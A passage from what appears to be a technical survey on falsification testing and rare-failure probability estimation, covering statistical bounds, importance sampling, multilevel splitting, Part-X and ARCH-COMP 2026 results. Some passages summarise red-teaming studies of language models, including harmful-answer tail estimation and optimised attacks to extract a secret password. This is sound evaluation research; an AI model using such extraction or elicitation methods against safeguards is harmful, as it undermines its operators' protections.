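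Researchers now use black-box checking mainly to find bugs. *Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Checking for Fast Bug Detection* (Pellen, Rodríguez and colleagues, 2025) calls a limit on the number of states a strong and typically unrealistic assumption. In its version of the method, passing every test means only that the search found no evidence of a violation. The study covered 77 models of real network software and controllers. When learning the full model was possible, checking every intermediate model found violations with 3.4% of the tests needed to learn the full model first. On a harder set of industrial benchmarks, the method detected 94% of the violations and missed the other 6%.

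### Why no method works for every system

Even knowing the equations exactly is not always enough, because whether a system can reach an unsafe state is undecidable in general. This is true of hybrid systems, which combine continuous motion with switches between modes, like a car whose controller changes from cruising to emergency braking.

A hybrid system can simulate a computer program. A continuous variable can store a whole number $k$ as $2^{-k}$. Halving the variable adds one to $k$, doubling it subtracts one, and a switch can test whether $k$ is zero by checking if the variable equals 1. Two such variables and a finite set of modes are enough to carry out any computation. If the system is built to enter an unsafe state exactly when the program finishes, then an algorithm that could always decide whether such a system is safe could also decide whether any given program finishes. Alan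 Turing proved that no algorithm can do this.

The methods above are consistent with this result because each covers only some systems or leaves some cases undecided. Suppose a tester knows a valid Lipschitz constant for the car-following system and keeps halving the grid spacing. If the lowest robustness is above zero, the spacing eventually becomes small enough to prove the system safe. If it is below zero, a test eventually finds a counterexample. But if it is exactly zero, the system is safe and no grid is fine enough to prove it, so the search never ends.

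## Statistical bounds on the chance of failure

Proving the redesigned follower safe by testing it on a grid required 46,656 tests and a known Lipschitz constant. A tester who can accept a small chance of failure needs far fewer tests and doesn't need to know how robustness varies between the tested points. The result is an upper bound on the chance of failure, which is weaker than a proof that the system never fails.

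### What a run of passes establishes

Let $p$ be the probability that a run fails when its input comes from a stated distribution. As with random search, $n$ independent tests all pass with probability $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the value of $p$ at which this probability falls to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n=0.05,\qquad p=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}.$$

A thousand passes therefore give a bound of about 0.3%, and 2,995 passes give a bound of 0.1%. The formula does not depend on the number of control points, so 2,995 passes are enough whether the input signal has six or 40.

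The 95% describes the procedure. If the true failure probability is above 0.1%, fewer than 5% of testers who each run 2,995 tests will see no failures. This differs from a 95% chance that this particular system fails less than once in a thousand runs, which would also require some prior view of how likely different failure probabilities are. (If every value of $p$ is equally likely beforehand, the two numbers almost coincide.)

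A system can fail once and still meet the bound, but the tester then needs about 4,742 tests instead of 2,995. The tester has to choose between the two plans before testing starts. Someone who plans 2,995 tests, sees a failure and then extends the series gives a bad system two chances to pass, which raises the error rate above 5%.

Hoeffding's inequality is a more general tool that applies to the average of any independent measurements between 0 and 1. If $\hat p$ is the average of $n$ measurements and $p$ is the true mean, then

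$$\Pr\big[\,|\hat p-p|\ge t\,\big]\le 2e^{-2nt^2}.$$

Setting the right-hand side to 0.05 and $t$ to 0.001 gives about 1.84 million tests, roughly 600 times as many as the exact calculation. This version covers errors in both directions, but that accounts for only a small part of the difference, since the one-sided version still needs about 1.5 million tests.

Most of the difference arises because Hoeffding's inequality must also hold for an event that happens half the time, and estimating such a probability to within 0.001 takes about a million tests. The observed rate of a rare failure varies much less from sample to sample, and the exact calculation takes this into account. Hoeffding's inequality is useful when each test produces a score, such as the fraction of a trip that a car spends too close to the one ahead, but for a plain count of failures it requires more tests than the exact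 calculation.

After engineers change the controller to repair a failure, earlier passes no longer count towards the bound, because they are evidence about a different system. If the engineers rerun the same 2,995 inputs, they may have tuned the new version to pass them. Fresh inputs avoid this problem, but repeated attempts raise the chance that some version passes by luck. Suppose five successive versions each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing on any run, and the engineers test each on 2,995 fresh inputs until one version completes them all without failure. The chance that at least one does is about 23%.

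### Kalra and Paddock's mileage calculation

Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, applied this arithmetic to road vehicles. Human drivers in the United States were involved in about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. For 95% confidence that autonomous cars do no worse, the cars would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death ($3/(1.09\times10^{-8})$). A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to drive that far.

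Measuring the death rate takes longer than bounding it. To estimate a rate of 1.09 to within 20%, the fleet would have to drive about 8.8 billion miles, which would take 400 years. The calculation assumes that the cars' software stays the same throughout and that the test routes resemble the roads where customers will drive.

Simulation makes the required miles faster to accumulate without changing the formula. If each simulated trip covers ten miles and takes a minute to compute, 275 million miles take 52 years on one computer, or about three weeks on a thousand. The distribution of simulated trips then has to match real driving closely enough to represent events that happen once in tens of millions of trips.

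### Why the bound fails for tests that an optimiser chose

The formula $(1-p)^n$ assumes that every test has the same chance $p$ of failing, whatever happened in earlier tests. An optimiser breaks this assumption by using earlier results to choose the next input.

For example, the narrowing cross-entropy search described earlier will probably never test a value above 0.95 for the second control point. Suppose that only these values cause failures, and always do, and that inputs come uniformly from the cube, so the failure probability is 5%. Then 3,000 independent tests would produce about 150 failures, but 3,000 tests chosen by the search would probably produce none, and applying the $3/n$ rule to them would give a bound of 0.1%.

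Passing 3,000 tests from a search for failures can be stronger evidence than passing 3,000 random tests, if the search is known to find failures in similar systems. But the strength of that evidence depends on how well the search works on this particular system, which the passes do not measure.

The opposite mistake is to estimate the chance of failure by dividing the number of failures a search finds by the number of tests it ran. If 200 of 1,000 tests fail after an optimiser has found a failure-prone region, the 20% reflects how long the optimiser stayed there. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, make the same point about automated red-teaming, in which programs search for prompts that make a language model misbehave. Such a search can show where and how a model fails, but not how likely those failures are.

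Adding random tests to any search makes it complete and can also preserve the bound. If every tenth test in a series of 30,000 is drawn independently from the stated distribution, and all 3,000 random tests pass, the 0.1% bound holds. The other 27,000 tests do not contribute to the bound, but they may find a failure that random tests would miss.

### Why the bound covers only one distribution

Suppose a tester draws the six car-following control points uniformly from the cube 2,995 times and every test passes. This result bounds the falsifying volume at 0.1% of the cube. If real drivers keep every control point in the middle third of its range, however, their driving covers only $1/3^6 = 1/729$ of the cube, so only about four of the 2,995 tests resembled real driving.

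If the real distribution never gives any input more than $K$ times the density that the test distribution gives it, then

$$P_{\text{real}}\le K\,P_{\text{test}}.$$

If real driving is uniform within the middle third, $K$ is 729 and the 0.1% bound becomes 73%. When $K$ is unknown, the tests give no bound for real driving.

Eshra and colleagues show how much an estimate can depend on the distribution of prompts. They estimated how often language models respond to a prompt with at least 20,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). They drew each 40-token prompt at random, using a language model's numerical representations of words. For Nemotron-Nano-9B-v2, the estimate was 54.5% when the representations came from the model itself and 0.93% when they came from a small Qwen model. Eshra and colleagues describe these estimates as controlled reference measures and warn against reading them as failure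 rates in actual use.

### Importance sampling

When failures are very rare, a tester can sample them more often than they occur and then correct for it. Importance sampling draws inputs from a second distribution $q$, called the proposal, and gives each input a weight:

$$\hat P_{\text{fail}}=\frac1N\sum_{i:\,\rho(x_i)<0} w(x_i),\qquad w(x)=\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}.$$

Here $p(x)$ is the density of $x$ under the stated distribution. An input that is ten times as likely under the proposal as under the stated distribution has a weight of one tenth. The estimate is correct on average if the proposal can produce every failure that the stated distribution can.

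Suppose that in each five-second block the lead car brakes as hard as possible with probability 0.01, independently of the other blocks, and that the follower fails only if this happens in both the third and fourth blocks. The failure probability is then 0.0001. The tester uses a proposal that raises the probability of hardest braking to 0.5 in those two blocks and leaves the rest unchanged. Each test now fails with probability 0.25, and each failing test has a weight of $(0.01/0.5)^2=0.0004$. If 250 of 1,000 tests fail, the estimate is $250\times0.0004/1000=0.0001$, with a standard error of about 5% of the estimate. Ordinary sampling would need about 3.3 million tests to be equally precise.

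The best possible proposal would produce only failures, in the same proportions as the stated distribution:

$$q^*(x)=\begin{cases}p(x)/P_{\text{fail}} & \text{if }\rho(x)<0,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

In importance sampling, if the proposal distribution drew only failing tests, in proportion to their original probability, every weight would equal $P_{\text{fail}}$ and a single test would give the exact answer. Building this proposal requires knowing which tests fail and their total probability, so testers approximate it, for example with the cross-entropy method.

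*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) uses importance sampling to estimate the chance that a language model gives a harmful answer to a given prompt. The proposal distribution is an unsafe version of the model, made by altering its internal activations so that harmful answers become more common. With 500 samples, the method can estimate probabilities of about one in 10,000, a rate at which 500 ordinary samples would usually contain no harmful answers. A tester with only black-box access cannot alter the activations and would need another proposal distribution.

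### A precise estimate that misses most of the failures

In the braking example, suppose the follower has a second fault that makes it fail if the lead car accelerates as hard as possible in the first block and brakes as hard as possible in the second. The acceleration has a probability of 0.03 and the full sequence has a probability of 0.0003, so the true failure probability is about 0.0004.

The proposal doesn't make the second fault more common, so about three in four series of 1,000 tests never trigger it. The tester then reports a failure probability of 0.0001 with a standard error of 5%, although the true value is four times as large. The tester can't detect the underestimate from the results, because the standard error reflects only the variation among the observed failures.

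A run that triggers the second fault without hardest braking in the third or fourth block has a weight of about 3.9, nearly 10,000 times the weight of the other failures. One such run raises the estimate to about 0.004, ten times too high. A jump this large is a useful warning, but most testers in this example would never see one.

A common safeguard is to draw some tests from the original distribution. If one test in ten comes from $p$ and the weights account for this, no weight can exceed 10. A particular second fault of probability $r$ then appears in each test with probability at least $r/10$, so after $N$ tests without it, the 95% upper bound on $r$ is about $30/N$. For 1,000 tests this is 3%, which is 300 times the estimate of 0.0001. Importance sampling can therefore give a precise estimate of a known fault's probability but only a weak bound for faults that the proposal does not target.

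### Multilevel splitting

Multilevel splitting, also called subset simulation, avoids choosing a proposal in advance. It approaches the failures through a series of easier events. Let $F_1$ be the set of inputs with robustness below some positive threshold, $F_2$ the set below a lower threshold, and so on, until $F_m$ is the falsifying set. Each set contains the next, so

$$P_{\text{fail}}=\Pr(F_1)\,\Pr(F_2\mid F_1)\cdots\Pr(F_m\mid F_{m-1}).$$

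A probability of one in 100,000 becomes a product of five probabilities of one in ten, each of which is easy to estimate. Using the settings that Eshra and colleagues chose, the method would work as follows in the car-following example:

1. Draw 1,000 inputs from the stated distribution and simulate them. If the 100 lowest results are below +6 m, then +6 is the first threshold, and about a tenth of all inputs lie below it.
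2. Start a random walk from each of those 100 inputs. Each step makes small changes to the control points, accepting or rejecting them so that likely inputs appear more often than unlikely ones. If the new run's robustness is above +6, the walk stays where it was.
3. Take nine steps in each walk. Together with the starting points, this gives 1,000 inputs that approximately follow the stated distribution within the region below +6.
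4. Use the 100 lowest of these to set the next threshold, and repeat until the next threshold would be zero or below.

Suppose the method sets four thresholds, and 300 of the final 1,000 inputs cause a failure. The estimated probability of failure is $0.1^4\times0.3$, or 0.00003, after 4,600 simulations. The same number of independent tests would most likely produce no failures.

Eshra and colleagues ran this procedure on ten language models with published weights and two commercial ones. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 at its high reasoning setting, they estimated the chance of a response of at least 20,000 tokens at about 0.034%, using 3,700 evaluations. The successive thresholds were 878, 1,719 and 8,118 tokens. For GPT-5.4, the estimate was 1.3%. In four cases they repeated the procedure five times, and the average estimate always fell within the 95% interval from ordinary sampling. They claim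 accuracy only for the range of probabilities that these comparisons covered.

The method needs a score that distinguishes between safe runs. Eshra and colleagues point out that tied scores can bias the estimate, because a threshold may not separate exactly the worst tenth of runs. For the forbidden gear sequence, every safe run has the same robustness, so the method cannot select a worst tenth.

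Splitting can also miss an isolated fault. Suppose the fault that the walks approached gradually has a probability of 0.00003. A second fault, with a probability of 0.0001, occupies a small region where robustness drops abruptly from +9 m to below zero. Inputs just outside that region look safe, so the walks move away from them. If the steps are also too short to jump into the region, the method can find the second fault only if one of the first 1,000 draws hits it, and in about 90% of runs none does. Most runs would then estimate the failure probability at about 0.00003, when it is actually 0.00013. Five independent runs would all miss the second fault about 60% of the time, and their close agreement would make the wrong estimate look reliable.

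### Part-X

Fitting a surrogate model is another way to estimate robustness at untested inputs. Part-X, an algorithm by Pedrielli and colleagues, is designed to map the whole falsifying set. It divides the search space into boxes and fits a separate Gaussian process in each, so it can represent a robustness function that jumps from one part of the space to another.

In each undecided box, Part-X runs some initial tests, then adds more where its model predicts the largest drop below the lowest robustness found so far. It estimates the lowest and highest plausible robustness in the box by computing the model's prediction, plus or minus a multiple of its standard deviation, at many random points. Part-X classifies the box as safe if the lowest value is above zero and as failing if the highest is below zero. Otherwise it cuts the box into two or more pieces along a randomly chosen axis.

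For example, suppose the model's least favourable prediction in one car-following box is +4 m, with a standard deviation of 1 m. With a multiple of 1.96, the lower limit is about +2 m, so Part-X classifies the box as safe. In another box, a prediction of +1 m with a standard deviation of 1.5 m gives a lower limit of −1.9 m, so Part-X cuts that box. Part-X continues to run some tests in classified boxes, mostly those where its models assign the most probability to failure, and can withdraw a classification if new results contradict it. The search ends when the simulation budget runs out or every box is either classified or too small to cut. Part-X then estimates the falsifying volume.

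Pedrielli and colleagues tried Part-X on a simulated F-16 with an automatic ground collision avoidance system. The search varied the aircraft's initial roll, pitch and yaw, and the aircraft had to stay above the ground for 15 seconds. They ran Part-X 50 times at each starting altitude, with 5,000 tests per run, and compared it with the same number of uniform random tests.

At 2,300 feet, both methods found failures in every run and gave almost the same volume, about 0.07%. At 2,338.4 feet, Part-X found a failure in four of its 50 runs, while random sampling found none in 250,000 tests. At 2,350 feet, neither method found a failure. For the 250,000 random tests there, the $3/n$ rule gives an upper limit of 0.000012 on the volume. Part-X reported an upper limit of 0.000000048, which is 250 times lower.

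That lower limit depends on the Gaussian processes being accurate for the untested inputs. Pedrielli and colleagues also calculated it from the variation among the 50 runs, so it does not account for an error that all the runs share.

They prove separate bounds on how much volume Part-X misclassifies. In a box with $n$ tests, the chance of exceeding the tolerated error is at most

$$\delta=\frac{\ln(1/\pi)+\ln(1/\alpha)+2\ln n+1}{n},$$

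where $\pi$ is a probability of failure taken from the box's model and $\alpha$ is a chosen significance level. The guarantee for the whole space multiplies $1-\delta$ over all the boxes. With 100 tests, $\pi=0.01$ and $\alpha=0.05$, $\delta$ is about 0.18. For only ten such boxes, the product is 0.14, so the theorem guarantees the result with a probability of just 14%. Results of this type also normally assume independent draws, but Part-X chooses many of its tests by Bayesian optimisation.

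### From a simulator to a real machine

Akella, Rosolia and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Verification of Safety Critical Autonomous Systems via Bayesian Optimization*, use a search in a simulator to bound the failure probability of a real machine. Let $d$ be the settings that the tester controls and $h^*$ the lowest robustness that the simulated system has for any $d$. Suppose that, for every $d$, the real run stays within a distance $\varepsilon$ of the simulated one with probability at least $1-\lambda$. Suppose also that moving a run by $\varepsilon$ changes its robustness by at most $L\varepsilon$. Their theorem is then

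$$h^*\ge L\varepsilon\quad\Longrightarrow\quad \Pr[\text{the real system meets the specification}]\ge 1-\lambda\ \text{ for every } d.$$

The result follows because every simulated run has a margin of at least $L\varepsilon$ and, with probability $1-\lambda$, the difference between simulation and reality is smaller than that margin.

Akella and colleagues applied the theorem to a Segway, a two-wheeled machine that must balance. Its tilt had to stay below 0.7 radians while it drove towards one goal and then switched to another. The tester could choose both goals from a five-by-five grid and the switching time from 0 to 10 seconds. In 300 pairs of real and simulated runs, the tilts differed by less than 0.125 radians about 95% of the time. The researchers then used Bayesian optimisation to choose 300 simulated tests, in which the lowest robustness was 0.225 radians. Since $L$ is 1 and 0.225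 exceeds 0.125, they concluded that the Segway would stay within its limit with a probability of at least 95% for every choice of goals and switching time.

The optimiser has to have come within 0.1 radians of the true minimum. Akella and colleagues assume that it did, citing a proof that the method converges in expectation. But that proof describes what happens as the number of tests grows without bound, and 300 tests can cover fewer than half of the 625 ordered pairs of goals.

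The 95% figure for the simulator's accuracy is also uncertain. If 15 of the 300 differences were above 0.125, the data support an accuracy of only about 92% with 95% confidence. The data also pool different settings, whereas the theorem requires the accuracy to hold for each one. A simulator could be wrong every time for one sharp turn and still be right in 95% of the pairs.

Akella and colleagues tested the real Segway seven times with the worst settings they had found, and it stayed within the limit each time. Seven passes give a 95% confidence upper bound of 35% on the failure probability for those settings. That is too few runs to confirm the 95% figure, though they could have exposed a badly wrong conclusion.

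*Learning Performance Bounds for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) uses a version of Bayesian optimisation to bound the minimum robustness to within a chosen tolerance and with a chosen probability, instead of assuming a minimum. It uses the same method to bound the largest difference between the simulator and the real system. This gives the tester a rule for when to stop, but any such rule relies on assumptions about how robustness behaves between tests.

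| Method | Assumption | Can tests check it? |
|---|---|---|
| Part-X | The inputs lie in a bounded space | Yes, because the tester chooses the space |
| Part-X | Robustness is bounded | Physical limits usually ensure it |
| Part-X | The space divides into regions where robustness is smooth | No, a narrow jump can lie between tests |
| Part-X | The parameters controlling the surrogate's smoothness are known | No, and in practice Part-X estimates them from the tests |
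| Part-X | The initial surrogate passes cross-validation (predicting tests left out of the fit) | Yes, but only at tested points |
| Segway bound | Robustness has a known Lipschitz constant with respect to the run | Yes, it follows from the formula for the specification |
| Segway bound | The simulator is accurate enough for every setting | Partly, by repeating real runs at chosen settings |
| Segway bound | The search found the lowest robustness | Tests can disprove it but not confirm it |

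### Forecasting failures from smaller samples

The $3/n$ rule is of little use when a system is tested a few thousand times and then run billions of times. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) try to extrapolate from the tests to deployment. A language model can answer the same prompt differently each time, so even a prompt that seems harmless has some probability of producing a harmful answer, which they call the elicitation probability. Like robustness, it measures how close a prompt came to causing a failure.

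The method converts each elicitation probability $p$ into a score, $\psi=-\ln(-\ln p)$. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with unusually large values, suggests that the logarithm of the fraction of prompts above a given score is often linear in that score when the score is high. The method fits a line to the ten highest scores in the evaluation and extends it to higher scores.

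For example, suppose the top prompt in a hundred has $-\ln p=20$ ($p$ is about two in a billion) and the top prompt in a thousand has $-\ln p=10$ ($p$ is about five in 100,000). If the straight line continues, each further tenfold increase in the number of prompts halves $-\ln p$ again. The top prompt in 10,000 would then have a probability of 0.7%, and the top prompt in 100,000 would have 8%. An evaluation with 1,000 prompts might therefore produce no harmful answers, and its results could still be used to predict them at a larger scale.

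Jones and colleagues tested the forecasts on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They generated 100,000 prompts for each substance and used 100 to 1,000 of them to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. In most of these experiments they measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which takes little compute but misses other ways of giving the same information.

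The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50, so some of the other forecasts must have missed by much more. A simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude. Its forecasts were too low, which is the worse mistake for safety, 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the straight-line method.

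The method assumes that evaluation prompts and later prompts come from the same distribution. Jones and colleagues did not study changes in this distribution, but they note that attackers may adapt their prompts to the model. They also note that ten scores are few to base a forecast on, and that an evaluation may be too small to show the shape of the extreme tail. Their largest deployments contained 500,000 prompts, so the forecasts for billions of prompts remain untested.

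In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) used the method to forecast the highest probability that a response would begin with an offensive word, using real prompts that a public dataset had marked as toxic. The forecast was too low for all eleven models they tested, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters.

Their explanation resembles the missing-fault problem in importance sampling. If a rare kind of prompt is much more dangerous than the rest and the evaluation contains no examples of it, the line describes only the common prompts. Schwarzer and Niekum built such a case by telling a model to keep a password secret and then trying to extract it. Specially optimised attacks made up 0.32% of the prompts, so an evaluation of 44 prompts usually contained none, while a deployment of 891 usually contained at least one.

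The $3/n$ rule still holds here. If 44 independent prompts all fail to extract the password, the bound is about 7%, so a dangerous group of 0.32% is well within it. Forecasting from the same 44 prompts gives a much stronger conclusion, which depends on the line continuing beyond them. As Schwarzer and Niekum point out, if scores on common inputs carry little information about scores on rare ones, no forecasting method that uses only the common inputs can solve the problem.

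They therefore changed the model instead of the forecasting method, training it so that its riskiest prompts followed the line. In the password experiment, this reduced the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60 on passwords not used in training. The training needed a safeguard because a model can become more predictable by becoming more dangerous. Without the safeguard, the squared error fell from 2.9 to 0.33, but the highest probability of revealing the password rose from about 11% to more than 50%.

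## Benchmark competitions between falsification tools

The most direct way to compare how well search methods find faults is to run many tools on the same systems. ARCH-COMP has done this in a falsification contest every year since 2017.

Khandait and colleagues describe the 2026 edition, in which eight tools took part. Their tables also include uniform random sampling as a baseline. The 30 requirements cover five synthetic models and seven engineering models: a car's automatic transmission, an engine's fuel control, a neural network that positions a levitating magnet, a line of five cars, an F-16 that must not hit the ground, a steam condenser with a neural-network controller, and a pacemaker. Each tool had ten runs at each requirement, normally with up to 1,500 simulations per run.

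In the chasing-cars benchmark, the tester controls only the first car, so any disturbance has to travel down the line. Requirement CC1 is that the gap between the last two cars never exceeds 40, and almost any tool can break it. CC4 is much harder to break. It requires that, at every moment in the first 65 seconds, a five-second stretch in which the last gap stays at 8 or more begins within the next 30 seconds. To break it, the tester has to make the last gap drop below 8 at least once every five seconds for about half a minute.

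### Two input formats and a check on the results

In the free format, participants decide how to build input signals from control points, as long as their choices are "reasonable". In the fixed format, the rules prescribe the form of the signal. For the transmission, for example, the throttle and brake can jump to new values at most once every five seconds.

The format can matter more than the search method. Requirement AT51 is that the car stays in first gear for 2.5 seconds whenever it shifts into it. In the free format, random sampling falsified AT51 in one of ten runs, after 923 simulations. In the fixed format, it did so in all ten runs, after 20.5 simulations on average. For AT52, the same rule for second gear, random sampling needed fewer simulations in the free format, averaging 4.1 compared with 74.1 in the fixed format. The tools CRLFal and FlexiFal ran only the fixed format, and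 the free-format table repeats their fixed-format results. The fixed format therefore gives the fairer comparison, and the figures below come from it unless otherwise noted.

Participants run the tools on their own machines and submit the input signals they believe are counterexamples. Tanmay Khandait, the report's first author, then checks that each signal stays within the allowed ranges, that the verdict is right, and that the reported robustness agrees with it. He also belongs to the team behind Ψ-TaLiRo, one of the tools, but he applies the same checking program to every entry, though the program does not yet support the F-16 or the synthetic models.

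Some rejected results turned out to be correct. One fuel-control requirement limited the throttle angle to less than 61.2 degrees. The tool ARIsTEO produced signals just below this limit, but the export file rounded them up to exactly 61.2, so the checker rejected them. The check keeps false counterexamples out of the tables, but it cannot detect counterexamples that a tool missed.

### Where random sampling is enough

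Random sampling has fixed-format results for 22 requirements. It found violations of 15 of them in all ten runs and of three more in six to eight runs. The other four held in all 15,000 random tests. The table shows a selection, with the number of successful runs followed by the average number of simulations. A dash means the tool has no result.

| Requirement | Random | ARIsTEO | ATheNA | CRLFal | ForeSee | GLLMPro | Ψ-TaLiRo |
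|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AT1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 / 31 | 8 / 473 | 10 / 1 | 5 / 1,132 |
| AT53 | 10 / 1.5 | 10 / 1.7 | 10 / 13 | 10 / 13 | 10 / 1.3 | 10 / 1.7 | 10 / 4 |
| AT54 | 10 / 48 | 10 / 31 | 10 / 119 | 10 / 23 | 10 / 40 | 10 / 161 | 10 / 37 |
| AFC27 | 0 | 10 / 6 | 9 / 242 | – | 10 / 2.5 | 10 / 1.3 | 10 / 102 |
| AFC33 | 0 | 0 | 0 | – | 10 / 1 | – | 0 |
| CC2 | 10 / 12 | 10 / 11 | 10 / 84 | 10 / 4 | 0 | 10 / 1.1 | 10 / 15 |
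| CC4 | 0 | 0 | 1 / 557 | 8 / 44 | 8 / 523 | – | 1 / 1,387 |
| CC5 | 10 / 37 | 10 / 33 | 10 / 92 | 10 / 4.5 | 10 / 52 | 7 / 251 | 10 / 32 |
| CCx | 6 / 397 | 8 / 231 | 3 / 47 | 10 / 40 | 10 / 102 | – | 10 / 244 |

An average over ten random searches is uncertain by about a third, so small differences between the averages mean little. One entry also breaks the stated rule that averages cover only successful runs. Ψ-TaLiRo succeeded once on CC4, yet the table gives a mean of 1,387.3 and a median of 1,500. The mean fits if the nine failed runs were counted as 1,500 simulations each and the successful run took about 373.

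About two thirds of random inputs break AT53, the rule about staying in third gear, so no search method can improve on random sampling by much. On CC2, random sampling found a counterexample after 12 tests on average, but ForeSee, which uses QB-robustness to avoid comparing quantities with different units, found none in ten runs.

### Where guided search is needed

AT1 sets a speed limit of 120, which full throttle exceeds by a narrow margin. CRLFal and GLLMPro broke it in every run, while random sampling, ARIsTEO and ATheNA never did. ATheNA's failure is surprising because its developers had given it a hint for this requirement. It uses simulated annealing to minimise a weighted average of robustness and a score that an engineer writes by hand. For AT1, the handwritten score had 60% of the weight and favoured high throttle and low braking. This steered the search in the right direction,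 but the search did not get close enough to full throttle to break the limit.

The fuel-control requirements limit the error in the air-to-fuel ratio. AFC29 applies during normal driving, and random sampling found a violation after 25 tests on average. AFC27 applies after a sudden rise or fall in the throttle. Random sampling never found a violation of AFC27, while five guided tools each found one in all ten runs, and ATheNA found one in nine.

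AFC33 applies the same limit as AFC29 when the engine is in its high-power mode. Random sampling, ARIsTEO, ATheNA and Ψ-TaLiRo found no counterexample in any run. FlexiFal, which fits a decision tree to past tests, found one in every run, after an average of 170 simulations. ForeSee found one on its first simulation in all ten runs. This is very unlikely to be luck, since 15,000 random inputs contained no counterexample. ForeSee probably starts from a particular point, such as a corner or the centre of the search space, that is a counterexample. If so, the result is little evidence of how well the rest of its search works.

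In 2026, no tool found a violation of the steam-condenser requirement, SC, which requires the pressure to stay between 87 and 87.5 from 30 to 35 seconds. The tester varies a single input between 3.99 and 4.01. ARIsTEO, ATheNA, ForeSee and Ψ-TaLiRo tried it in both formats, and FalCAuN, which uses black-box checking, tried it in the free format.

*ARCH-COMP 2025 Category Report* (Khandait, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) lists a tool called FReaK that broke the condenser benchmark, SC, in all ten free-format runs, after 45 simulations on average. The checker confirmed all ten failures. FReaK fits a linear model to past simulations, computes which states the model can reach, and solves for the trajectory with the lowest robustness. It then tries that trajectory's input on the real simulator and refits the model if the simulation passes. FReaK did not enter in 2026, so the known failure is missing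 from that year's table, and someone who saw only those results might conclude that the condenser is safe.

### A reinforcement learner and a language model

CRLFal, new in 2026, trains a neural network to choose the next stretch of input during a run. Ordinary robustness gives the network little information about which of its choices helped. At every step, CRLFal instead uses the partial run to calculate how much the current behaviour contributes to breaking the specification, and rewards the network accordingly.

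Its developers entered it only for the transmission and the chasing cars, which together have 16 requirements, and allowed it only 100 simulations per run. It broke 15 of the requirements in every run and CC4 in eight of ten, needing at most 54 simulations on average for any requirement. This is the strongest record on those two models in the 2026 tables, although it was slower than random sampling on some easy requirements, including AT53 and AT51. The tables don't show whether the method works as well on the other models.

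The other newcomer, GLLMPro, uses a language model, a version of GPT-5 from August 2025, to propose inputs. The model receives the requirement, the signal names and the robustness of earlier tests, and suggests up to eight inputs at a time. GLLMPro discards suggestions that are malformed, out of range or repeated, and these do not count towards the 1,500 simulations.

On AT1 and on AT2, which limits engine speed, GLLMPro's first suggestion produced a counterexample in all ten runs. For the pacemaker, GLLMPro needed 4.8 simulations on average, while random sampling needed 576 and found a counterexample in only six of ten runs. But GLLMPro was slower than random sampling on AT54, the rule about fourth gear, and it failed in three runs on CC5, for which random sampling always found a counterexample. GLLMPro also has no results for AFC33, CC4 or SC, three of the hardest requirements. A missing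 result can mean that a tool did not support the requirement or that its developers did not take the time to run it, so these gaps are not failures, but they make GLLMPro's overall record look better than it might have been.

Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues found a similar pattern when they compared their own language-model tool, LLM-Falsifier, with the 2025 entrants in the free format. With at most 100 simulations per run, it matched or beat every entrant on 14 of 21 requirements. On six, it succeeded with its first simulation in every run. It never falsified AT51, AT54 or SC. AT51 and AT54 concern gears, and the language model was apparently no better than a numerical search at crossing their plateaus.

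They also tested how much signal names matter, using a smaller model. When the prompt listed ten unnamed numbers, the model needed 25.2 simulations on average to violate AT1 and failed in one run of ten. When the prompt included the specification and called the inputs "throttle" and "brake", the average fell to 1.4. But on NNx, a requirement for the magnet controller, the model succeeded on its first simulation in all ten runs even without names. A language model tends to propose simple inputs, such as a constant value, which random sampling almost never produces.

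The competition has also published its benchmarks for years, along with ATheNA's hand-written hints about where the failures lie, so a language model may have read them in training. Neither set of results shows whether a model recalled an answer or worked it out. A test on an unpublished system would be more convincing.

Counting simulations also makes language models look better than they are when simulations are quick to run. LLM-Falsifier's strongest version took about 82 seconds per attempt on the transmission. Its developers say it is most attractive where each simulation is slow.

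### Why the organisers name no winner

Khandait and colleagues decline to name a winner because no tool had a definite advantage over all the others, and the tools work so differently that direct comparison is difficult. Many tools also have incomplete results. The organisers accept partial entries because some tools don't support every requirement or input format, and some need time-consuming tuning for each experiment.

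The simulation budgets also differ. CRLFal was limited to 100 simulations per run, while Ψ-TaLiRo's main method, a form of Bayesian optimisation, had 1,500 to share among all the requirements for a model. On the transmission model, it searched for ten kinds of failure with the budget other tools had for one, so its five successes in ten on AT1 are better than they look. The Ψ-TaLiRo team submitted nothing new in 2026, and the tables repeat its 2025 results.

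Hand-written guidance makes the comparison harder still. ATheNA's developers wrote a separate score for each requirement after reverse-engineering the model. For AT51 they gave robustness no weight, so the search only tried to bring the first three throttle settings close to 35%, 0% and 50% and to brake as hard as possible. That score nearly describes a counterexample, and an engineer has to understand the failure fairly well to write it. Even so, ATheNA took 86 simulations on average to find a violation of AT51, about four times as many as random sampling.

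FlexiFal's developers chose the amount of initial data by trial and error, looking for the smallest amount that still produced a counterexample. The table does not count those trial runs. Someone testing a new system would have to do them too, and would not know when to stop if the system had no failure. FalCAuN tries only a few values for each input, which for the transmission are 0, 50 and 100 for the throttle and 0 and 325 for the brake. Full throttle with no braking is therefore easy to reach, and FalCAuN falsified AT1 in all ten of its free-format runs. With the same values, it could not find a failure that requires the throttle to be at 35%.

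None of this breaks the rules, and engineers should use what they know when they test their own systems. *Search-based Software Testing Driven by Domain Knowledge* (Formica, Lawford and Menghi, 2025) argues for making more use of such knowledge. Two of the three develop ATheNA, and they report that hand-written scores improved the search in most of their experiments. But such a result depends on both the tool and the person who wrote the scores. Another engineer, with a less accurate idea of where the failures are, might do worse than random sampling.

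### Comparing Part-X's bounds with the counterexamples

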